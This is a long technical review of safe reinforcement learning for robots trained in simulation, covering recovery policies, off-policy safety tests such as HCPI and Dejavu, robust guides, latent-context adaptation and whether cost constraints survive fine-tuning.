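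The natural response is to intervene earlier, as SafeExplorer does. Its recovery policy takes over as soon as the robot strays too far from a stable posture, well before most falls become unavoidable. The permitted distance starts small and grows during training. SafeExplorer had 43 times fewer falls on Ant, 255 times fewer on HalfCheetah and 21 times fewer on a simulated Go1 than the same learning algorithm without a recovery policy. The comparison doesn't include what it took to obtain the recovery policy, which was already available when training began.

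When the safe policy intervenes early, it produces much of the experience the learner learns from. Suppose the learner drives towards a shelf too fast, the safe policy brakes, and the episode ends well. A standard update would treat the braking as the learner's own choice. SaGui reduces this kind of error by weighting each of the safe policy's actions by the learner's probability of taking it divided by the safe policy's probability of taking it. This ratio has no meaning for a recovery policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

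Daneshmand and colleagues instead update the learner only for the actions it chose itself, but count the reward from the whole episode. They proved that this gives an unbiased estimate of how changing the learner would affect the reward that the learner and guard earn together. On Ant, where rescues fail most often, SafeExplorer reached the target reward in all ten runs, while the five competing methods never reached it.

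The learner is therefore optimising the combined performance of itself and the recovery policy. It may learn to rely on being rescued, and could be unsafe alone. Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery policy stays active in deployment, and an engineer who trains a robot this way should keep that policy on after learning ends.

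## The case for testing every new policy before it acts

Domain randomisation, fine-tuning and guards all require the engineer to trust a training method. But a good method can still produce a bad policy, and the warehouse may differ from anything the method allowed for. Some researchers therefore argue that an engineer cannot tell from a policy's training whether it is safe in that warehouse. Tangri and Calliess add that engineers currently rely on judgement, or run a policy they have doubts about and see what happens.

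Their alternative is to let a new policy, the candidate, take over only if recordings of the baseline policy show that the candidate's expected cost is within the limit. Collecting these recordings adds no risk, because the baseline would have been running anyway.

### Estimating one policy's cost from another's recordings

The recordings show only the baseline's actions, but the candidate usually chooses among the same actions with different probabilities. Suppose the robot can either brake at a corner or keep its speed. The baseline brakes 80% of the time, and the candidate would brake 60%. The table shows 1,000 recorded passes.

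| Action | Baseline | Candidate | Ratio | Recorded unsafe events | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 80 | 60 |
| Keep speed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The baseline caused 180 events, or 0.18 per pass. The candidate would keep its speed twice as often as the baseline, so each event that followed that choice counts double, and each event that followed braking counts as three-quarters of an event. The weighted total is 260, or 0.26 per pass. If the limit is 0.2, the engineer knows that the candidate would break it, although the candidate has never driven the robot.

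This technique is importance sampling. In an episode with many steps, the weight is a product of ratios, one for each action so far:

J_C(π_new) = average over the baseline's episodes of Σ γ^t × (ρ₀ρ₁…ρ_t) × c_t

Here c_t is the cost at step t, and ρ_t is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the baseline's. An episode's probability also depends on the dynamics, but these are the same for both policies and cancel. The engineer therefore needs only the recordings and the two policies for this calculation, not a simulator.

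The formula leaves out the ratios after step t because later actions cannot change a cost that the robot has already incurred. This usually makes the estimate less noisy, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step problem in which omitting them doubles the variance, from 0.12 to 0.24.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating one policy is easier than finding the best one, because the recordings only have to cover the situations that policy would encounter. The survey recommends this evaluation as a check before deployment, as long as the engineer does not deploy the policy when the uncertainty is wide.

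### Why long episodes are hard

If the candidate is 5% more likely than the baseline to take each action in a 100-step episode, the weight at the end is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. If it is 5% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.006. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate.

If the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, the weights always average 1, but their variance grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

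| Candidate's probabilities | Variance after 1 step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.0025 | 0.28 | 11 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 50 | about 10¹⁷ |

No realistic number of recordings would give a useful estimate in the last case. A candidate policy for a long task has to stay very close to the baseline or differ from it in only a few situations.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, proposed weighting each state by how much more often the candidate would visit it than the policy that collected the data did, which avoids the long product. In their example, one policy mostly moves clockwise round a circle of states and the other mostly anticlockwise. Both visit every state equally often, so a single ratio for the current action is enough. In general, though, how often the candidate would visit each state depends on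 the unknown dynamics, so the engineer has to estimate it, and a safety test would also have to allow for errors in that estimate.

### HCPI and Seldonian algorithms

An estimate of 1.9 gives little assurance that a policy meets a limit of 2 if the estimate could easily be wrong by 1. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to use importance-weighted recordings to compute a lower bound on a policy's expected reward that holds with a chosen probability. They built a complete procedure on this bound in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (HCPI, 2015).

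HCPI uses a fifth of the recordings to find a candidate and the rest to test it. If the lower bound on the candidate's reward reaches a level the user chose, HCPI returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in use. The split is necessary because a search through many policies will find some that look good on its data by luck. Testing even two policies at a 5% error rate each can raise the chance of approving a bad one to 10%.

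Thomas and colleagues tried an exact bound and two approximate ones. On a simulated task in which a car must climb out of a valley, the exact version could improve the policy with 900 recorded episodes, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. When they ran the procedure repeatedly, the best approximate version found improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Across all versions, fewer than 0.6% of the policies approved on this task performed below the required level, far less than the permitted 5%. The exact bound was especially conservative, which is why it needed so much data.

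HCPI's guarantee weakens as the robot keeps learning. The original paper stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds was at most twice the error rate of a single round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to k times that rate. At 5% per round, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer limits the risk.

HCPI defines safety as earning enough reward. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define the undesirable behaviour separately. The user supplies a measure g, positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and an error rate α. The algorithm must then satisfy

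probability that g(returned solution) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − α

They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. One of their examples adjusted the rule that a person with type 1 diabetes uses to calculate an insulin dose before a meal, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common. In 200 trials with a simulated patient, the algorithm never broke this constraint, and it could improve the rule with one to five months of data. An ordinary algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar in its reward often made it more common.

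The insulin example used one randomly chosen dosing rule per day, so it needed only a single ratio for that choice instead of a long product of ratios. It also used an approximate bound, because exact bounds often need too much data. A warehouse robot could likewise pick one driving style per episode, but only if the engineer lets it try several styles while collecting data.

HCPI remains a standard point of comparison. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tested its method, which keeps the baseline's decision where the evidence for a change is weak, against two versions of HCPI.

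### Dejavu: a test that can stop at any time

Tangri and Calliess published Dejavu in November 2026. It applies the same idea to policies from a simulator and to an unlimited series of updates. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and penalising it for moving far from the baseline's choices. Then freeze it.
2. Calculate the candidate's weighted cost in each episode that the baseline has recorded in the warehouse.
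3. Compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost, including an allowance for any cost after the recordings end. If the bound is at or below the limit, promote the candidate to baseline.
4. Otherwise, record more episodes and check again. If the candidate reaches the data budget without passing, or looks unlikely to pass in time, refuse it and keep the old baseline.

An ordinary statistical test assumes the amount of data is fixed in advance. If the engineer repeats the test after every batch and stops at the first pass, each check is another chance to approve an unsafe policy by luck. Dejavu uses a bound, derived from an imaginary series of bets, that holds for all amounts of data at once.

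Call the candidate's weighted cost in an episode Y, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. Dejavu starts with a capital of 1 and bets that Y will be below m. Each episode multiplies the capital by

1 + b(m − Y)

where b is the size of the bet, which the algorithm sets without looking at that episode. If the candidate's expected cost equals the limit, the bet is fair. If it is higher, Dejavu loses on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1, never goes into debt and makes only fair or losing bets has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Dejavu promotes the candidate when the capital reaches 1/α, so an unsafe candidate passes with probability at most α, however often the engineer checks.

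For example, let m be 0.2, b be 0.5 and α be 0.05. An episode without any cost multiplies the capital by 1.1, and the most costly possible episode multiplies it by 0.6. The capital has to reach 20, which takes 32 cost-free episodes in a row. Most candidates have some costs, so they need more episodes.

### One error budget for endless updates

Dejavu avoids HCPI's growing error by fixing a total error budget and releasing it in shrinking shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole budget. Each new baseline gets the next share, which covers every candidate tested on that baseline's recordings. Dejavu divides the share among those candidates by a rule set in advance, so it can reuse the recordings after rejecting a candidate.

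Shrinking shares would make each test stricter than the last. Dejavu reduces this effect by carrying forward the allowance of any test that a candidate passes. This is valid because the analysis only needs to cover the updates up to the first unsafe promotion. Every earlier promotion was safe, so its allowance was not used on an error and is available again. In an unbroken run of promotions, the allowance per test approaches about 65% of the total budget instead of falling to zero.

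In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a probability of 0.075 for errors in the tests and 0.025 for an unsafe first baseline. If the method's assumptions hold, the probability that Dejavu ever deploys a policy that breaks the limit is at most the sum of the two, 0.10.

### What a poor simulator costs

The calculation of the bound does not use the simulator, so errors in the simulator cannot make the test more likely to approve an unsafe candidate. Such errors can still produce worse candidates. If the simulator understates the danger of cornering, for example, its candidates will corner too fast, and most will fail the test.

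The data needed depends on the slack, the distance between the candidate's true expected cost and the limit. In Tangri and Calliess's upper bound, halving the slack roughly doubles the number of episodes when the possible range of weighted costs is the main problem, and roughly quadruples it when noise is. Reducing the error allowance, α, takes less additional data because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Reducing α from 0.05 to 0.0005 requires about two and a half times as much data.

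Even an ideal candidate can take a long time to pass. In one experiment, the cost limit was 5 and the largest possible weighted cost was about 272, so m was only 0.018 and each cost-free episode would raise the capital by less than 1%. At the first test's allowance of about 0.019, a candidate would need roughly 430 cost-free episodes to pass. Each episode had 1,000 steps, so a robot making ten decisions a second would have to run for about 12 hours.

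The test also limits how engineers can use real data. They must not use the current baseline's recordings, or even the fact that the last candidate failed, to train or choose a candidate. Otherwise the candidate might fit those recordings by luck, a problem HCPI solves by splitting its data. An engineer who uses this week's recordings to correct the simulator's friction has to test the resulting policy on new recordings.

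### Four methods compared

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with HCPI, CPO and SPiDR on three tasks. A simulated runner incurred a cost for exceeding 3.21 metres per second, a navigating robot for entering a hazard, and an agent crossing a small frozen lake for stepping on an icy tile. Each method started from the same safe policy and ran 20 times per task, with different random seeds.

The deployment environment was also a simulation, made harder than the one used for training. In deployment, the motors of the runner and the navigating robot were 10–30% stronger than in training, and the navigating robot also responded one step late. On the lake, the setting for a successful move was 0.5 in training but between 0.3 and 0.4 in deployment.

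| Method | Source of new policies | Safety in deployment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Training simulator | Within its guarantee on all three tasks | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Varied simulators, with a penalty for disagreement | Safe on all three | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | A fifth of the deployment recordings | Safe on all three | Barely improved |
| CPO | Learning directly in deployment | Often broke the limit | Highest |

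CPO's theory allows for such violations. The method's high reward shows how much performance the safe methods gave up.

HCPI took one small learning step from 64 deployment episodes before each test, while Dejavu trained each candidate policy for 4.1 million simulated steps. HCPI's poor result therefore does not show that its test is worse than Dejavu's. A fairer comparison would have run both tests on the same candidates.

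SPiDR used no deployment data during the measured runs, while Dejavu used 80% to 96% of its budget, which was 10 million steps on the two robot tasks. But Tangri and Calliess chose SPiDR's penalty weight by trying four or five values per task in the deployment environment, and did not count those trials. They used a separate benchmark to set Dejavu's clip and its penalty for leaving the baseline. SPiDR may also have been at a disadvantage on the two robot tasks, because its simulators varied only motor strength, while the deployment environment also changed mass and damping.

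Twenty runs are enough to detect a large violation of the guarantee, but could easily miss a moderate one. If Dejavu's true chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy during a run were 15%, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing unsafe policies in two or fewer of the 20 runs, which is consistent with the promised 10%.

### When the guarantee holds

Dejavu needs a starting policy that is already safe in deployment. If a controller has worked in the warehouse for years, the engineer has one. Otherwise the engineer has to run an untested policy there to find out whether it is safe, so Dejavu does not remove the risk of the first run. For the runner, Tangri and Calliess trained the starting policy to a simulated cost limit of 0.5 when the deployment limit was 5. They chose 0.5 after a trial in the harshest version of the deployment environment, and a warehouse engineer could not run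 such a trial. The starting policy therefore still depends on the cautious preparation that supporters of zero-shot transfer recommend.

The proof also assumes a known maximum for the product of ratios. In practice, Dejavu caps the product, at about 2.7 in the experiments. This keeps rare episodes from dominating, but whenever an unsafe event follows a product above the cap, the candidate looks safer than it is and is more likely to be approved. HCPI's bound also caps large weights, but it is computed from rewards rather than costs, so the cap makes a candidate look worse and more likely to fail the test.

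Tangri and Calliess measured how often this mattered by tracking the average weight, which would be 1 if Dejavu never cut anything off. It was 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for the navigating robot and 0.98 on the lake, so the assumption did not hold exactly in any task, and the theorem as proved did not strictly cover these runs. If the loss was spread evenly across the runner's episodes, their formula allows the test to underestimate cost by up to 20, against a limit of 5. The error would be that large only if every step involving a lost weight was also unsafe, which is very unlikely, and separate test episodes confirmed that the results were within the guarantee.

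A related problem arises if the baseline never takes some action that the candidate would take. The recordings then have no data to reweight for that action, and the estimate omits its cost. Many industrial controllers always respond to a given situation in the same way, so an engineer would have to add some randomness, and do so safely, before using their recordings.

Dejavu also assumes that episodes are independent and start from the same distribution of states. A robot that works all day without a reset violates this assumption, because a shelf it knocks askew in the morning is still askew in the afternoon.

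The dynamics must also stay the same. A policy that passes in summer may break the limit in winter, when people bring snow in on their boots, and Dejavu has no step for withdrawing a policy after promoting it. HCPI also assumes fixed dynamics, and Thomas and colleagues warned that its guarantees are only approximate if the dynamics change. Tangri and Calliess leave continuous operation and changing dynamics to future work.

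### SafeAPT: careful trials of ready-made policies

If there is no baseline to learn from, the engineer can make the first trials as cautious as possible. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first prepares a large collection of policies in simulation. For each region of possible goals, it keeps the policy with the best worst-case safety score across simulators with different physics. It then chooses among these policies on the real robot.

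Two statistical models predict each policy's reward and safety score on the real robot, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The models start from the simulated scores and adjust after every trial. SafeAPT considers only policies whose predicted safety score, minus a chosen multiple of its uncertainty, meets the limit. It then picks the one with the largest expected improvement in reward. With a multiple of 2, the chance that a trial breaks the limit is at most 2.3% if the safety model is accurate.

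In one simulated test, a lander had to hover 100 metres above an asteroid with unknown gravity without dropping below 40 metres. It first hovered at about 200 metres, then came down as the model's uncertainty fell. Kaushik and colleagues ran this test 15 times, with 20 trials per run, and the lander never broke the limit. When they used the simulated safety scores without updating them, it broke the limit an average of 2.2 times per run.

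SafeAPT was also tested on a physical Kuka arm that had to hit a hockey puck to a target without letting it slide too close to the edge of a table. In eight runs of 15 trials, SafeAPT had no violations. Without updates to the safety model, it averaged 4.4 per run. This is evidence from real hardware, which Dejavu does not yet have, though it comes from one short task.

But SafeAPT runs a policy before it has any real-world evidence about that policy, and its first predictions come from the simulator. If the simulator omits a hazard, the first sign of it may be a collision.

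## Can training alone prepare an agent for deployment?

Much of the dispute over whether to use zero-shot transfer or fine-tuning is about whether training can cover every difference between the simulator and the warehouse. If it can, letting the robot keep learning among people is a needless risk. Otherwise, a frozen policy will eventually face conditions it handles badly, and it will keep handling them badly.

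The same question applies to a guide, which also has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Guides trained under disturbance

Yang and colleagues' proof covers a guide only if everything that affects cost works the same way in both environments. Zubia and colleagues wanted guides that stay safe when the dynamics change, and they assumed the engineer can't list the possible changes in advance, so they disturbed the guide's actions during training. Disturbing a command changes the resulting movement, much as a slippery floor would.

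They tried three methods. With random noise, the robot carries out (1 − α) times the guide's action plus α times a random one, so α sets the strength of the disturbance. Adversarial disturbance replaces the random action with one from another policy, which learns to cause as much cost as possible. The third method adds no disturbance and instead gives the guide a bonus for high entropy, meaning more varied actions.

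The guides learned in three simulated navigation tasks. The first has one fixed hazard and a cost limit of 5, the second has five hazards that change position and a limit of 8, and the third has eight hazards, eight loose objects and a limit of 25. Zubia and colleagues then ran each guide in its training task under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each ranging from half to one and a half times its normal value. The table shows the cost in the worst combination for guides trained with random noise.

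| Noise (α) | First task (limit 5) | Second task (limit 8) | Third task (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 | 353.3 | 635.0 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 692.8 | 725.0 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

In the first task, the guide trained with noise of 0.29 had a worst-case cost of 3.2, compared with 805.1 without noise. In the third task, the worst-case cost was higher with the same noise, at 859.0 compared with 536.9 without it. A single outlier does not explain the increase, since the average over the worst tenth of combinations was 754.0.

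Zubia and colleagues warn that their figures come from one batch of guides, which is too few to compare noise levels, so the results don't establish that 0.29 is right for simple tasks and wrong for cluttered ones. In the first task, a guide listed with zero noise had a worst-case cost of 805.1, while another listed with a zero entropy bonus had a worst-case cost of 147.4. If only luck separated them, it can change the result more than fivefold.

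The figures do support the weaker claim that some guides are far more robust than others, because each guide's reported cost is fairly accurate. An engineer could therefore train many guides, test them all under varied physics and keep the best.

Even the best training may not be enough to keep an agent within safety limits. Of the 36 guides trained with random or adversarial disturbance, only two met the limit in every combination, both in the first task. In the second and third tasks, no guide met the limit even on average over the 64 combinations. Disturbed actions may imitate some physical changes poorly. Random noise varies from step to step and partly cancels out, whereas extra weight affects a robot at every step.

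### Robust guides that teach badly

In deployment, the guide also has to rescue and teach a student. Zubia and colleagues used the safety jump-start, which compares costs in the first round of training, to measure how well the guide does this. They used two kinds of student, one that draws its actions from a probability distribution and one that always chooses the same action in a given situation, apart from added noise.

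The guide with the worst-case cost of 3.2 raised the first kind of student's cost by 195% in the worst combination of mass and friction, compared with having no guide, although it lowered the cost by 19% on average over all combinations. The same guide lowered the second kind of student's cost by 63% even in the worst combination.

Zubia and colleagues point out that a policy that does nothing is safe under almost any physics but teaches the student nothing. A guide that takes a few more risks may lead to fewer accidents overall. The late handover may also matter, because a guide tested alone controls the robot from the start and never has to recover from a student's mistakes.

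A robust guide can also work very well. Zubia and colleagues did a full training run in the second task using the guide trained with noise of 0.29. They made the robot 50% heavier and halved the friction, which was the hardest combination for the average guide. The robot was safe almost from the first round, and early on it earned much more reward than a robot with an ordinary guide. This was one of 64 combinations. In the combination that suited this guide least, one kind of student had a first-round cost 86% higher than without a guide, and the other kind had a cost only 56% lower.

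### How large a set of dynamics is large enough?

The theorem in the same paper extends Yang and colleagues' result to changed dynamics. It keeps their assumptions about actions, limits and the mapping between states. Let P₀ be the training dynamics and U the set of dynamics that the warehouse might have. If U is bounded, there is a distance δ such that

if π meets the limit under every P with ‖P − P₀‖ ≤ δ, then π meets it under every P in U

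The proof removes details that don't affect cost, then sets δ to the distance between P₀ and the farthest member of U. Every possible warehouse then lies within δ of P₀, where the policy is safe by assumption.

The theorem is sound, but an engineer can't use it without knowing δ, which depends on the warehouse. There is also no general formula for how much noise produces robustness over a given distance. Zubia and colleagues note that formulas exist only for special cases, so they tried different noise levels instead.

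Choosing a very large δ to be certain of safety can make the agent too cautious to be useful. Suppose a robot must always be able to stop within 1 metre. Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), where μ is the floor's friction coefficient and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the engineer is sure that μ is at least 0.8, the robot can drive at about 4 metres per second. Its top speed falls to about 2 metres per second if μ might be as low as 0.2, and to about 1 metre per second if μ might be 0.05, as on ice. If the set includes a frictionless floor, the only safe policy is never to move.

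Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that is safe over the whole set. They suggest looking for the largest distance at which one exists, or accepting a cautious policy that at least reduces violations. They also note that a safe policy is easy to find when some action adds nothing toward the safety limit, as in their own tasks. The warehouse robot can do this by standing still, but then it delivers no boxes.

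A set of simulated dynamics also covers only the variations its designers thought to include. Eight values each for mass and friction give 64 combinations, and eight values each for five quantities give 32,768. A computer can sample from these combinations, but sampling can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out.

### Working out the new physics without new weights

A robot could avoid the problem in the braking example if it could tell a dry floor from an icy one. It could then drive at 4 metres per second on the dry floor and 1 metre per second on the icy one.

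*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves that a policy that cannot tell which conditions it faces must lose something, however long it trains. Suppose keeping speed at a corner scores m higher than braking on a dry floor and m lower on an icy one. A policy that keeps its speed with probability p loses p × m on ice and (1 − p) × m on a dry floor, so it loses at least m/2 on one of them. If the loss is only in reward, the policy can stay safe by always braking. But if the safe action differs between floors, no single action is safe on both.

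Their method freezes the network's weights after training and lets its inputs carry the new information:

1. Across many simulators, an encoder network learns to turn recent experience into a few numbers, called the latent context, which describe the current environment. The policy and critics receive these numbers as extra inputs.
2. In deployment, the encoder recalculates the context as the robot moves. Every step adds an estimate with its own uncertainty, so the combined estimate becomes more precise.
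3. While there is little data, the algorithm judges each action by the worst part of its predicted range of future costs, for example the worst quarter. If that is too high, it shifts the action towards a safer one. As data accumulates, it includes more of the range and the robot becomes less cautious.

Han and Feng tested this on a navigation task and on a simulated car in a line of traffic. In the car task, the cost rises as the time to a collision gets shorter. The table gives average results across 64 simulated deployment environments per task.

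| Training method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Adversarial training | 24.1 | 13 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Latent context | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |

Only the latent context method met both limits. SPiDR, which had passed its own tests on two real machines, narrowly missed one limit, though its results depend heavily on the penalty weight. The driving rewards varied so much between runs that the differences in that column mean little.

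Most of the improvement on the navigation task seems to come from the context itself. Without the extra caution in the third step, the method's average cost was 10.1, far below the 35.9 of plain domain randomisation. The caution mattered mainly at the start, when the robot would otherwise exceed the limit until it had collected enough data. Adding it kept the average cost below the limit throughout.

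These are averages over many environments, so the robot may still have broken the limit in some of them. The method also assumes that the deployment environment stays the same. Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as a dry road turning icy, to future work.

Their safety theorem has the form

cost in deployment ≤ d + L × ε(N)

where ε(N) is the average error in the context after N steps of real experience, and L is the most that expected cost can change per unit of error. If L is 4 and the error is 0.5, the cost can exceed the limit by up to 2, so the extra caution has to save at least 2. Han and Feng prove that a suitable level of caution exists once N is large enough, which may not be the case on the robot's first steps.

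The theorem also requires the real environment to lie within the range of the training simulators, a weakness it shares with Zubia and colleagues' result. The engineer can't measure L or the error in the warehouse. Han and Feng estimate both in simulation and in practice use the median estimate, which is too low for about half of the simulated environments.

Accurate information about the physics is not enough to prepare an agent for unfamiliar conditions. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) compared their method with six algorithms that received the true values of gravity, mass, friction and two other quantities. In unfamiliar conditions, those algorithms either earned little reward or failed to keep safety violations reliably low. The new method had to estimate the physics from recent movements,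 but it also had a shield that predicts where each possible action would take the robot and rejects actions that lead too close to a hazard. The shield widens its safety margin when recent predictions have been poor. The method balanced reward and safety well on all four types of task, even with more obstacles and physical values outside the training range. Kwon and colleagues still warn that engineers could become falsely confident if they trust such a shield in conditions that its training data barely covers.

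### The first episodes

A policy that adapts to its surroundings must act before it has learned much about them. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tested an agent on maps where most obstacles were near the centre during training and near the edges afterwards. On the navigation tasks, the agent could not sense an obstacle until it touched it, but its violations fell from episode to episode as it remembered where it had been hit. It did this without updating its weights. Two competing methods that updated theirs failed to combine good performance with fewer violations, so changing the weights is not always the better way to adapt. However, an agent that has to hit obstacles to find them is unsuitable where those obstacles could be people.

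In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested a method that keeps the agent's network frozen but adjusts a Lagrange multiplier after every episode, starting from zero. On all five benchmarks, the agent exceeded its cost budget less often after the first episode than during it. Over whole deployments on the four robot tasks, it exceeded the budget in 14% to 18% of episodes.

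An additional check on each action doesn't necessarily make an agent safer at the start. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) used a shield that made actions less likely if their predicted future cost exceeded the remaining budget. On two navigation tasks, the shielded agent at first had a higher cost than the same kind of agent without a shield. Its average cost was 25% lower from the third episode on one task and 20% lower from the second episode on the other.

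Han and Feng's approach of starting cautiously and relaxing later is the most convincing answer to this problem so far. It works only if the engineer correctly judges how cautious the agent should be at first, and that judgment again depends on the simulators.

### What training covers well and badly

Training best prepares an agent for changes in physical quantities that the engineer can name and bound, such as mass, friction, damping and motor strength. The bounds don't have to be perfect. In Han and Feng's driving task, the brakes had between 50% and 100% of their normal force in training and only 20% to 50% in deployment, yet the average cost stayed within the limit.

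Confidence is much less justified when a robot touches objects. The forces between a robot and a box depend on shape, material and the exact point of contact. They also appear suddenly, whereas SPiDR's guarantee assumes that cost changes gradually with the robot's state.

Camera input poses a different problem, because engineers can vary lighting and colours in simulation but cannot list everything a camera might capture. A policy that fails to recognise a hazard may not slow down.

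If every training simulator leaves out an effect, whether the agent stays safe when it meets that effect in deployment depends on luck. Training with SPiDR was cautious enough to keep the agent safe when the simulators left out tyre forces, but it may not be cautious enough for other omissions.

New kinds of obstacle are hard to foresee. Knight and Achiam's simpler robot coped with moving people but got stuck on stationary poles. Inferring the physics wouldn't have helped, because a pole doesn't change how the robot accelerates or brakes.

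The case against training alone therefore rests partly on how the methods work. Zubia and colleagues, Han and Feng, and the studies of adaptation from past episodes all changed a simulator's parameters or moved its obstacles. None tried a different contact model, a camera or a real machine. Training alone may well be enough for a warehouse with known floors and loads and no people, but engineers have no good evidence that it is enough once people share the aisles.

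### What would settle the question

The decisive experiment would test policies on differences from training that their designers had not prepared for. One team would build the simulators and train the policies. A second team would choose what to change in the tests on real machines, such as the surface of the boxes, the lighting or the kind of obstacle, and keep its choices secret until the tests began.

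To test whether training alone is enough, a comparison should include a frozen policy, one that infers its surroundings, and one that fine-tunes. All three should be trained in the same simulators and given the same number of real trials for choosing settings. Safety violations should be counted from the first episode, because an agent that becomes safe only after 20 collisions was not prepared by training alone. Each method should also be trained several times, because individual guides differed widely in Zubia and colleagues' tests.

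If the frozen policies stayed within the limit, the only reason to fine-tune would be better performance, which fine-tuning has achieved on real robots. If the frozen policies broke the limit and the inferring policies did not, engineers could keep the weights fixed and still let the robot adapt. If only fine-tuning brought the robot back within the limit, some learning during deployment would be necessary.

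Such a test would need about 300 consecutive trials without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy causes accidents in fewer than 1% of trials. SPiDR's hardware tests used only five or ten trials.

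## Does constraint satisfaction survive further training?

Supporters of fine-tuning expect a robot to keep behaving safely as it continues learning in the warehouse, because the cost limit stays in the objective. Published experiments have produced conflicting evidence on this.

Yang and colleagues ran one of these experiments as a comparison for their guide. They pre-trained agents with CPO and with a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic in three navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments. In pre-training, the agents earned reward for moving around, which gave them a safe policy to start from. The researchers then replaced this reward with one for approaching and reaching a goal.

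Over ten runs per task, the pre-trained agents were no safer than agents that learned the goal task from scratch, and pre-training sometimes seemed to do harm. It improved the final policy only for CPO on the easiest task, which has a single fixed hazard, though the improvement there was large. The pre-trained agents even had an advantage over SaGui's guide, because they received the same inputs in both stages, including the direction of the goal.

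Knight and Achiam had found the opposite in 2020, when pre-training among walls greatly reduced the total cost of fine-tuning their four-legged Doggo.

### What differed between the two experiments

Knight and Achiam changed the obstacles and kept the reward. Yang and colleagues kept the hazards but introduced a new reward, which makes a trained reward critic wrong even in places the robot knows well. For example, if driving at full speed earned 1 per step in pre-training, a critic with γ = 0.99 would assign a value of 100 to driving in circles at full speed, although this is worth nothing under the new reward. Yang and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the new reward, and found it most evident in the soft actor-critic agents, which started with the old reward critic.

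A new reward can also make the Lagrange multiplier too small. In the first section's example, fast driving delivered 10 boxes with 5 unsafe events, careful driving delivered 8 with 2, and a multiplier of 0.8 was enough to favour careful driving. If each box now earns 3 instead of 1, fast driving scores 30 − 0.8 × 3 = 27.6 and careful driving scores 24. The multiplier has to exceed 2 before careful driving scores higher again, which takes five updates at the same step size. However, this does not fully explain why pre-training failed to make agents safer, because it did not make CPO safer either, and CPO recalculates the weight on cost at every update.

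The algorithm explains little, since both experiments used a constrained form of soft actor-critic. The policies differed more. Doggo's network had memory and received the last cost as an input, while the navigation agents had plain networks without memory.

Knight and Achiam credited their success to the similarity of their two environments. By that reasoning, pre-training should have worked even better for Yang and colleagues, whose hazards and dynamics did not change at all. It did not, so a similar environment is evidently not enough when the task is different.

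The measures also favoured Doggo. Knight and Achiam compared total cost with that of a robot that first had to learn to walk, so pre-training could remove a long stage in which cost built up. The wheeled and sliding robots in the other experiment had less to learn. Total cost can also be low even when an agent exceeds the limit for a period. Yang and colleagues plotted cost curves against the limit, which would show such a period.

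The change of reward is the most likely reason for the conflict, but neither experiment isolates it. To do so, researchers would have to test one robot and one algorithm with new obstacles, with a new reward, and with both together. Mani and colleagues found that knowledge of danger could survive a change of task, but they had stored some of that knowledge in a separate network.

### How errors in the critic spread

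A critic can also become wrong when the reward stays the same. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* studied this in more than 100 training runs on three robots: a Franka Emika Panda arm that had to lift a cube, a Go1 that had to follow commands, and a race car that had to park at a goal. The researchers trained each policy with soft actor-critic, first in simulation and then on the real robot. When they updated the policy as often as the critic and at the same learning rate, training was unstable and none of the robots improved.

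They trace the problem to a "downward spiral":

1. The policy chooses actions that worked well in the simulator. The real robot responds differently, so the critic's estimates are wrong even for familiar actions, and the robot ends up in states it rarely met in training.
2. The critic overestimates the value of some of these actions. The next update makes the policy more likely to choose them.
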